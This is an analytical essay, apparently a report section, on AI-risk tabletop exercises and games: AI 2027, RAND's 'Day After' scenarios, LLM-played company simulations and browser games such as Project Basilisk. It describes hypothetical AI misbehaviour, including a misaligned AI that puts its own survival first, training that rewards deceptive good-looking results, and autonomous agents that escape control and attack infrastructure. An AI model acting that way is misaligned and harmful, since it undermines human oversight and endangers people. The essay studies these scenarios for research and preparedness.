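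The risks players discussed changed during a session. In the first turns, especially in sessions held before ChatGPT came out, they worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophic risks. The facilitators take this as a sign that the game broadens people's view of the dangers. But the technology tree introduces more dangerous systems as the game goes on, so players would have had to discuss them even if their beliefs about the real world hadn't changed.

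Players often refused to accept that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators wonder whether this shows good judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and point to the East India Company as a precedent. The players' resistance is mildly reassuring, because a game that moved every belief in the direction its designers favoured would look more like persuasion.

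Avin and colleagues say they pointed out the game's fast timeline in every debriefing, the discussion after play in which players compare the story with the real world. Nobody has reported whether players remember this warning as well as they remember the story.

The study does document how the views of its three facilitators changed. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war between the great powers. They also concluded that information and lobbying would not change how companies and governments behave unless the incentives changed too.

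The facilitators also gradually became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their independence. Players in the role of the Chinese government were usually at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States. In the Singapore session, China's player was careful about the final system but deceived everyone else throughout the game. Most players were American or European, and the facilitators admit that many of them were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so the facilitators' change of mind rests partly on how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders.

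The facilitators had long practice with a fast fictional timeline that included a boom in AI products, yet they write that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 still surprised them at a gut level. They adjusted by thinking it through. The game was also built on the assumption that big companies like Alphabet and Microsoft would lead, with start-ups as occasional shocks. By 2024 the facilitators acknowledged that small start-ups were producing the most innovative AI.

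## The AI 2027 tabletop exercise: a fixed pace and a dice roll for the AI's values

In the AI 2027 exercise, the pace of AI progress comes from a published forecast, and a dice roll determines the AI's values. The players decide most of the rest. In Intelligence Rising, teams also affect how fast AI advances, because they decide how much talent to put into research.

### From exercise to scenario and back

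The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, runs the exercise. It published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. The writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same events.

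The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, trends in computing power and test scores, and comments from more than 100 people. New sessions now take their starting position and pace from the story, so a session that ends much as the story does is not independent support for the forecast.

The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 sessions, according to its *About Us* page. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other groups can run the exercise too. Sentient Futures ran it once unchanged to learn the mechanics, according to its *AGI Animals Wargame*, then wrote its own scenario about animal welfare, with roles for meat producers and animal advocates.

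### A session

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. About a dozen took part in the session that Adler joined. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. The organisers had chosen people with experience in fields such as AI and national security, and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the session.

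Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, the company is called OpenBrain and runs 200,000 copies, which make its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own version.

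The AI Futures Project starts the exercise here because it considers this the last point at which its forecast is anywhere close to robust. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then but will consider extreme moves soon afterwards, and in the exercise the players choose those moves.

In the forecast, AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027, so if each half-hour round covers three months, the players reach that point in only about three rounds. Players who think this is absurdly fast can say so, but the AI still gets stronger on schedule. The fixed pace is useful because people who disagree about timelines can set the argument aside and work out what they would do if AI did move this quickly, though their conclusions depend on that assumption.

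Most sessions end with superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to a world war. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The game's fixed pace largely explains why superintelligence arrives, and the cyberattacks are unsurprising because the game opens just after a successful one. The wars and the passive governments are more informative because they result from the players' choices, but the team gives no counts, so it is hard to say how typical they are.

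### Rolling for values

Adler first rolled dice to set the AI's values. The reasoning is that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values. Adler rolled an AI that "isn't evil" but puts its own survival first, which suggests that the possible results are not simply good or bad.

Neither the AI Futures Project's description of the exercise nor Adler's account of the roll gives the odds of a misaligned AI. The odds matter because they reflect the designers' estimate of how hard alignment is. A player can learn very little about them from one session. Suppose you think it equally likely that the dice produce a misaligned AI one time in three or two times in three. One bad roll makes the second possibility twice as likely as the first. But the roll is evidence only about the designers' rules, which could be wrong about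 real AI.

In the AI 2027 exercise, the roll comes before anyone has made a decision, so players can't improve their chances of a good result and must deal with whatever they get. Players of the AI Launch Game, by contrast, improve their chances by spending years building up Safety before the final roll.

That fits the exercise's starting point, when the company has already trained its AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its AI to follow written goals and rules but can't check whether the training worked. As training goes on, its researchers catch the AI lying less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

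But the scenario also explains how the AI got its values, which a dice roll leaves out. Training rewarded results that looked good to the company, so the AI learned to produce results that looked good. A developer might avoid this by changing what it rewards or by taking more time. A player who sees only the dice could conclude that alignment is pure luck, whatever a company does beforehand.

The opening roll leaves out the trade-off between safety and speed found in the formal race models, but a small rule change would add it. Suppose a company's AI is misaligned on four of the six faces of a die, and the company could cut this to two by waiting one round. The players would then have to decide whether lowering the chance of misalignment from two in three to one in three is worth letting China catch up.

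### Playing the AI

Adler published this account in June 2025 in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. According to its title, the simulation changed how Adler thinks about AI risk. Adler played a misaligned AI trying to succeed, and so saw the crisis from the AI's side.

The exercise also had a flaw, which Adler points out: a real superintelligence would soon be far cleverer than any person playing it, so Adler's plans were probably all worse than the ones it would come up with. If the players manage to contain a human-played AI, they have shown little about whether they could contain a real one. An AI victory is more worrying, but it doesn't prove that a real AI would win, because the people playing governments lack the staff, intelligence reports and weeks of deliberation that a real government would have.

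The lesson a player draws from the game may depend on the roll. If the dice had produced an AI that shared human values, Adler would have spent the session on quite different problems, even though the real-world danger would have been the same.

Adler was also an AI researcher who already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the exercise did not have to persuade Adler that alignment is difficult. Adler's report of a change is one volunteer's account of a memorable afternoon. It is good evidence that the exercise can affect an expert, but poor evidence of how it affects people who start with no opinion or the opposite one.

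### What the date 2027 meant

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, which doesn't imply that they thought AGI would probably arrive by then. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later, because they see only a 25% chance that it will exist by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* notes that the team's medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland recalls that the story's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, even the earliest median on the team was 2028, but the story kept its original date.

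Enough readers misunderstood this that the team added a clarification to the top of the scenario in November 2025. Players don't see the clarification unless the facilitator brings it up.

The speed of the takeoff is a separate assumption, and it matters more to the exercise because it determines how much players can do in each round. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything within 2027. The AI Futures Project calls this roughly its median guess but says it could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A three-month round could stand for 15 months or less than three weeks. A government could pass a law or negotiate a treaty in 15 months, but it might not have time to meet twice in three weeks.

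### How the forecasts moved

The forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. The AI Futures Project updated the forecasts in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and again in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hurried to publish new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because they thought the matter urgent.

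One milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, a similar milestone. Another, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
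|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely; medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| July 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 1.5 years later than before |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: probably during 2027 |

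The August and November forecasts describe what the team expects if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Assuming no deliberate slowdown makes the forecasts well suited to a game with a fixed pace, but less useful for predicting what will happen.

### The scenario against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities, such as test scores, was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised their figure to about 75% after getting more data, and by August they put it between 70% and 90%.

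The scenario reaches full automation of coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take roughly 28 months, until August 2027, and at 65% it would take roughly 32 months, until December 2027. Even the slower pace would delay the milestone by only about a year.

The story has held up better on technology than on politics. The August update describes the section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very on-point. The section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", seems to have been wrong. In it, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and gather the country's computing power at a single site, and the forecasters think they would probably have heard if this had happened. They predicted that China's best models would be six months behind America's, which is close to the four-month gap in one analysis of test results.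 They were too optimistic about security at the American companies. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although they suspect they chose a bad survey to measure it.

These are the forecasters' grades for their own work. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a project with no ties to them, gives each prediction its own page with the evidence for and against it. Its maker uses AI agents to gather the evidence and approves each change of status by hand. But the maker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one reference point, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

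All this evidence concerns the months before April 2027. The game covers the period after that, when the important question is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. The first detailed evidence on that question came in November 2026.

### METR's estimate

METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively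 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration, which growth in computing power does not explain, to help from AI.

Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). They conclude that reality is five months *ahead* of the scenario on this measure. That would put October 2026 level with about March 2027 in the scenario, the month before the exercise begins.

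In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what such a speed-up means for the researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

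Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the desired gain, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

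The comparison with the scenario is sensitive to METR's central figure. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With that lower estimate, AI's share would be about 1.3, slightly behind the scenario. The scenario has AI doubling the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026, which by its own conversion speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.4.

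METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The researchers saw that evidence and still settled on a doubling, which is a good reason to give the central figure more weight than the ends of the range, though outsiders have to take this partly on trust.

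### What a player from 2025 would believe now

Someone who played in mid-2025 might have left convinced that AI would become superhuman by the end of 2027. In February 2026 that looked too early, because at 65% of the scenario's pace the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Nine months later, the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027. The player's belief would now be closer to the forecasters' view than it was at publication, but still somewhat ahead of it, since an AI that can replace researchers is not yet better than people at everything.

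As with Intelligence Rising, the exercise's pace was faster than most of its designers' median forecasts but has turned out to be closer to their later estimates. A player who merely copied that pace gets limited credit. The events are also still in the future, so the player agrees with the forecasters but hasn't yet been proved right.

A player who accepted the exercise's politics as well as its pace would have made worse predictions. By August 2026 there was no sign of a Chinese national AI project, yet the exercise opens with China close behind and holding a stolen copy of the best American model. This makes slowing down look dangerous from the start. Because the starting position already includes a close race between two governments, players who came away thinking such a race is inevitable got that belief from the setup.

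### An online version for millions

In 2025 the AI Futures Project advertised for a developer to build an online version of the exercise that might eventually reach millions of people. Even with 14 players per session, a million players would need more than 71,000 sessions, each with a facilitator. The team therefore proposed having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the other characters. It expected the online version to look and feel very different from the in-person exercise but convey similar content.

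One reader urged the team to support any mix of human and language-model players from the start, because a game built for one player is hard to convert later. Another recommended music and offered to write some. No public version seems to have appeared by December 2026, and the project's website offers only the in-person exercise.

Others have built parts of the idea. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes war games in which people at the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, played with or against characters run by language models. In *Contrary Research Retreat*, five teams play in a world inspired by AI 2027, and an AI game master reads every team's secret decisions and narrates what happens next.

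That game has no dice. Its makers promise that outcomes depend on the quality of each team's strategy, but the game master, a language model, judges that quality. Players can work out the odds of a die roll from the rules, but not whether the game master tends to reward bold plans, long explanations or talk of cooperation.

### Language models as players and judges

In a simulation from 2026, AI models replace all the human players. Claude plays Anthropic, and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek play the companies that made them. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a rival's influence.

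Claude, GPT and Gemini also serve as the judges. They check each proposed action against the rules before it takes effect, and can send it back twice. Afterwards they score the state of the world and each company's behaviour from 0 to 100. They also adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments, such as how much risk each will tolerate.

The first judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made arithmetic mistakes when working out whether a company could afford what it proposed, and they seldom justified their decisions. Newer models don't make these arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic errors are the least worrying kind, because an ordinary program can check for them.

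A score of 70 for good behaviour cannot be checked in this way. The designers combined the behaviour scores with a formula based on resources, and the weighting of the two heavily influenced the results. The companies bought computing power and invested when the formula counted for more, and communicated honestly and held back in the race when behaviour did. If people played this game, they could learn either that racing succeeds or that restraint does, depending on the weighting.

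The judges may also be biased towards related models. Claude's company consistently improved the most from its starting position, and Claude is on the judging panel. DeepSeek's model is the only player with no related model on the panel. Claude may simply have played better. Runs with outside judges would help to settle the question, but the designers report none.

The set-up also makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality. The companies always tell each other the truth about their actions, and the judges can read a player's reasoning as well as its moves. DeepSeek's model kept becoming more open and democratic than its assigned values called for, and the designers suspect the simulation itself encourages good behaviour. The Singapore Agreement, in which one player left a clause out of a treaty and hoped nobody would notice, could not have happened under these rules.

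The designers saw some of the patterns that facilitators had reported from Intelligence Rising, such as power concentrating in a few companies. But their games lasted only three turns, and their rules tie a company's income to the computing power and influence it already has, which favours whoever starts ahead. Language models may also have been trained on accounts of earlier war games, so the similar results are weaker evidence than the same results from a new group of people would be.

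An online exercise for millions would magnify any such bias. Intelligence Rising's facilitators handle the safety of advanced AI in different ways, so their players don't all face the same odds. If one language model judged every game, its mistakes would affect what every player learned.

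## RAND's "Day After" exercises: one crisis and officials who must judge the evidence

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, people playing senior US officials hear about a single AI crisis, argue about what is happening and recommend a response to the president. The exercises have no dice, scores or winners, and nobody decides whether the players' plans work.

RAND runs the exercises more to learn from the players than to teach them. Its analysts want to know what information officials would need in such a crisis, and which tools and plans they would wish they had. Predd and colleagues think AGI's effects could be enormous but are hard to foresee in detail, so they expect US policy to develop mostly in response to crises, which the government can at least prepare for.

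### Two hours, two turns

A session takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In the standard version they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of their department but doesn't have to imitate any real office-holder.

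In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players discuss their aims and the options their imaginary staff have drawn up, then recommend a response. In the second turn, they get new information, usually bad, and repeat the same steps. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

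The "Day After" format predates its use for AI, and a RAND book described it in 2003. The exercises are short, so RAND can repeat them often. By October 2025 its staff had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That works out at about 13 players per session. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND calls the programme Infinite Potential. The series of reports that Predd and colleagues began in 2025 also covers a pandemic scenario, which RAND ran ten times with 119 people.

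### Two Moonshots: is the claim true?

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times before publishing the results in October 2025. Players first see intelligence reports about China's programme to reach AGI. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its AI has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

Players have to judge both claims. The programme's $200 billion budget suggests that China's leaders are serious, but not that they can succeed within the planned 12 months. The company knows its own AI better than anyone, but it also has a reason to exaggerate.

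Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has AGI. Suppose also that a company with AGI would certainly announce it, and that one without it would claim to have it half the time. After the announcement, the player should raise the estimate to about 33%. If the government could run its own test, and the test was right 90% of the time, a positive result would then raise the estimate to about 82%. The players in Two Moonshots wanted this kind of capacity. Predd and colleagues report that the players stressed the government's need to understand the most advanced AI, both at home and abroad.

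Even a good test might not settle the matter, because people define AGI differently. Some mean an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, while others put more weight on how quickly it could become superhuman. Someone using the second definition may think there is far less time to act. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an effort to move beyond disagreements over definitions, but players' definitions still affected their advice in this scenario.

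Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. In the formal race model's terms, the first group showed more enmity.

Some ways of helping American AI could also make relations with China less stable in a crisis. The more aggressive responses appealed to players who saw a real advantage in reaching AGI first, and would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

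Players showed more support for helping American companies in general. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to work out in advance how it would cooperate with such companies.

This advice may partly reflect the order of events. Players hear about the Chinese programme first, so by the time the company asks for help they are already thinking about a race. RAND could measure this effect by reversing the two turns for half the groups.

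### Robot Insurgency: who did it?

In Robot Insurgency, the players first have to work out who is attacking them. A huge cyberattack has disrupted machines and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response players thought it called for | China's role |
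|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An AI acting on its own | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also feared more attacks, and said that not knowing whether any were coming would push them to respond more aggressively.

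In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now wanted to cooperate with China and strike back at the agents, but they didn't know how to strike back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also doubted that the government could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything else.

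Two groups discussed what civilians should do. Some players wanted them to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Players mainly recommended finding a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, setting up backups for critical infrastructure and writing a response plan before any crisis. They thought the analysis might require help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing AI that escapes human control.

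All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination. Only one pointed out a basic flaw in these plans, which was that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to coordinate. This is a good argument for running the same scenario with several groups.

Many players concluded that AI agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop, but RAND's writers had decided how far the agents spread. They chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. A player who left thinking that AI was the most likely culprit in a real attack would have got that idea from the script. The lesson about identifying the attacker is more robust, because it requires only that different attackers call for incompatible responses.

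Serving and former officials were also a minority of the players:

| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials (principals) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

People with government experience filled 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in the last session. Predd and colleagues report how many groups raised a point, which the Intelligence Rising study rarely does. But they don't separate officials' views from analysts', so the results are mainly evidence of what policy analysts think officials should do.

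### What players ask for when nothing has a price

RAND wanted to learn which capabilities and plans players would want, and notetakers also recorded ones that players only implied, so the reports' long lists of both are unsurprising. Players also have no budget, so they never have to choose between better backups and better analysis. Intelligence Rising forces such choices by limiting each team's policy actions.

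The same problem affects the European sessions described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each placed 15 to 20 senior officials in an imaginary cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so pressuring a single developer no longer helped.

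The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks, so they had to depend on what the developer told them. They also debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, which took time they could have spent responding. Afterwards they called for independent experts to evaluate AI for governments, and for agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis.

The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI for the British government, helped organise these exercises. The officials were therefore asking for something like the institute, after a scenario in which they had lacked it. They may well be right to want it, but the sessions show only that officials notice the gap when they face it. How often a real government would depend so heavily on a developer remains unknown from these exercises.

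### Advice without consequences

RAND writes both turns in advance, so players may regret their advice but never see its results. If a group in Robot Insurgency responds to the first attack by isolating data centres, it still learns a week later that the agents have spread around the world.

In the Intelligence Rising sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, by contrast, a government that ignored AI in the early turns faced a less stable world later. Players could watch a race develop from their own decisions. In Two Moonshots, the race has already begun when play starts, and no player has to decide whether to cut testing because a rival is catching up. The exercise can show how a race looks to a government that notices it late, but not how a race starts.

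It also provides little information about takeoff speed. RAND generally sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that the rest of the world has barely changed. It chose this short horizon because AI is improving quickly and it wanted to explore crises that could happen soon. Robot Insurgency, first played in spring 2025, is set even sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened in that period. The date was not a forecast, but a player who took it as one would have been wrong. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* treats AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility and its timing as uncertain.

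A fixed script does make sessions easier to compare. By the fourth turn of Intelligence Rising, no two groups are in the same situation, so it is hard to tell why they choose differently. In a RAND exercise, each group gets nearly the same briefing, and differences in their advice come mostly from the players and the way the facilitator leads the discussion. (The researchers made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions.)

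RAND may run one version of the exercise in which players can identify the attacker quickly, and another in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If it assigned groups to the versions at random, it could test whether these capabilities change players' decisions. The results would be stronger evidence than players saying they want the capabilities.

### Preparedness and prediction

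Girven describes the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". A plan for identifying an attacker could be useful whoever the attacker is, and worth having even if an attack is unlikely. But a government can't prepare equally well for everything. To decide how much to spend defending against escaped AI agents rather than ordinary hackers, it needs some idea of how likely each is, which the exercises don't provide.

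People may still treat a vivid scenario as a forecast. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes this criticism of AI companies that are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack. Lawson argues that in cybersecurity debates over the past thirty years, serious people have repeatedly imagined a catastrophe and the media have treated their concern as evidence that it is coming. Lawson is criticizing the companies' planning, not RAND's exercises, but a report that officials struggled with a rogue AI could easily be misread in the same way.

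RAND also uses the exercises for research. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five of them with interviews and a review of earlier work to suggest what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. This is sensible because the other sources provide some check on ideas that come up during play.

Girven goes further and says that the sessions reveal where experts' intuitions differ and how the quality of their decisions changes as AI speeds up. The notes can show where intuitions differ, but judging the quality of decisions would require a standard for a good decision, and the Robot Insurgency report doesn't set one. Its evidence is the notetakers' records and RAND analysts' interpretations of them.

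The latest report in the series that Predd and colleagues started, published in November 2026, covers 26 sessions about economic and social disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than existing safety nets could cope. They were playing through an economic crisis caused by AI, so we can't tell from the warning alone whether the session changed their minds or they already held that view.

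RAND does not appear to have published any survey of players' beliefs before and after a session. The closest substitute is the discussion at the end, when players reconsider their first recommendations. By then they know what caused the crisis, so they are describing what they would have done with better information, not whether they now think such a crisis is more likely.

RAND could easily add a survey that asks players, on arrival and again on leaving, how likely they think it is that AI agents will escape human control within five years. Two hundred sessions with 12 players each would give 2,400 pairs of answers. Because groups play the same few scenarios, RAND could also see which scenario changed players' answers most.

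## Browser games about running an AI company

Anyone can play a free browser game about running an AI company at home, without other players, whereas RAND's exercises need at least ten players and a facilitator. A program works out the result of every choice, and nobody leads a debriefing afterwards. The AI Futures Project wants its online exercise to work for a single player too, but hobbyists made single-player games first.

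### Making the numbers go up

Incremental games usually start with a button that the player clicks to earn currency. The player spends it on a machine that does the clicking, then on better machines. Players enjoy the growth, which rarely harms anything in the game.

Universal Paperclips, which the game designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, mocks the player's pleasure in making a number grow. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips and invests the proceeds in automation, including a program that learns to dominate the stock market. By the end, the player has turned the universe into a paperclip factory. The player has been acting as an AI with a single goal, tempted at each step by a bigger number. The makers of Project Basilisk and AI Lab both name the game as an inspiration.

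Compound growth strongly tempts players to reinvest income instead of spending it on safety. Suppose a lab's income doubles every five minutes if the player reinvests all of it. After 40 minutes, it will be 256 times as large. If the player spends half the income on safety, it doubles only every ten minutes and ends up 16 times as large.

Compounding also rewards players who delay spending on safety. If the lab starts with an income of 1 per minute, a player who always spends half on safety will have spent about 108 on it after 40 minutes. A player who reinvests everything for 30 minutes and then spends everything on safety for the last 10 will have spent 640, and will have four times the income. The AI Launch Game's designer also noticed this pattern. Unless a game punishes delay, for example with accidents that can happen early, its best strategy will be to race first and spend on safety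 later.

Manifund's *fund development of pdoom1*, the fundraising page for the 2026 downloadable strategy game p(Doom)1, lists as a risk that players might think "we can swerve into safety effort later". The game's main number is the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the player tries to keep low. Nobody can win, and the score is how long the player lasts. This design avoids rewarding growth, but it doesn't let players enjoy racing before they see the consequences.

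### The Choice Before Us

Nick made The Choice Before Us for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Entrants had until 30 November 2025 to submit work that explored or illustrated the key messages of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building AGI and superintelligence and proposes what to build instead. Aguirre was also one of the judges.

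The player runs a small research lab and buys upgrades to make its AI more capable. One early player was pleased to realise that the upgrades had been unlocking the letters "A", "G" and "I" one at a time. They had been building an AGI without noticing, much as players of Universal Paperclips destroy the world without meaning to.

As the lab grows, a rival appears that steals the lab's resources if the player builds too slowly. But everyone loses if the player builds too fast and neglects alignment. The interface also starts to misbehave as the AI becomes more powerful, because Nick wanted misalignment to feel unsettling instead of abstract.

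Late in the game, governments may adopt a safety framework, and the player's actions can help or hinder it. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and be shut down. By then the world depends on the lab's medicines, materials and climate technology, so the player is still under pressure to keep building. The formal race models don't include this pressure from customers, which would remain even if the lab had no competitors.

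Players win by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them. Nick describes this win and the shared loss but doesn't say how many endings there are.

Nick says the game is not a simulation and calls it optimistic, and the framework is its most optimistic part. In Intelligence Rising, at least one team usually cheated on such agreements. In Nick's game, the cheat gets caught and the player's main competitor disappears. Detecting a violation in time is the hard part, and the game does it automatically, so a player could easily conclude that a safety law would solve the race.

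The contest also set the game's conclusion before Nick designed the rules. A player who finishes the game convinced that Tool AI is the solution has learned what Aguirre recommends, but the game isn't evidence that Tool AI could compete with a rival's AGI, because Nick decided that it would.

### Project Basilisk

*Project Basilisk* (motion-cactus, 2026) puts the player in charge of an AI company trying to be first to AGI. Its developer published it on the games site galaxy.click on 1 March, after writing dozens of pages of design notes and backstory and using AI to help with the code.

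The player hires researchers and buys computing power and data. Investors provide money in funding rounds in return for a share of the company. The player must divide the computing power between research and paying customers. Research improves the product, a better product attracts customers, and their money pays for more research.

One winner posted a long guide that recommends putting customers first, because the company can't afford research without them. The player also spent heavily on data, but the model still had far less than it needed, and by the end the shortage had cut research speed to about 42% of normal. Cheap, automatically generated data was available early on, but the player warns that it can poison the model.

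The player loses if a rival reaches AGI first. Until then, customer demand depends on how far ahead the player's company is. The player who wrote the guide stayed between 0.4 and 1.4 years ahead and had plenty of customers. Another player trailed a rival until the final year, when their own growth suddenly accelerated sharply.

In Project Basilisk, the designer decides how fast the rivals move. An update on 31 March made them slower early in the game and faster late in it (*all updates for Project Basilisk*, 2026). People who played in early March therefore faced a different race from those who played in April, and any belief they formed about how close such a race would be depended partly on when they played.

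At one point in Project Basilisk, the player must choose between deploying a system early and waiting to verify it. One player who had tried both had never won after waiting, because early deployment brought in so much more demand. The player who wrote the guide chose verification and still won, but as far as they could tell, it only made things slower. In Intelligence Rising, no team on the verge of deploying transformative AI chose to wait. Project Basilisk's players restart and try the other option, so they can learn the disadvantages of waiting under the game's rules. They will learn little about its benefits if, as the guide's writer thought, it has none in the game.

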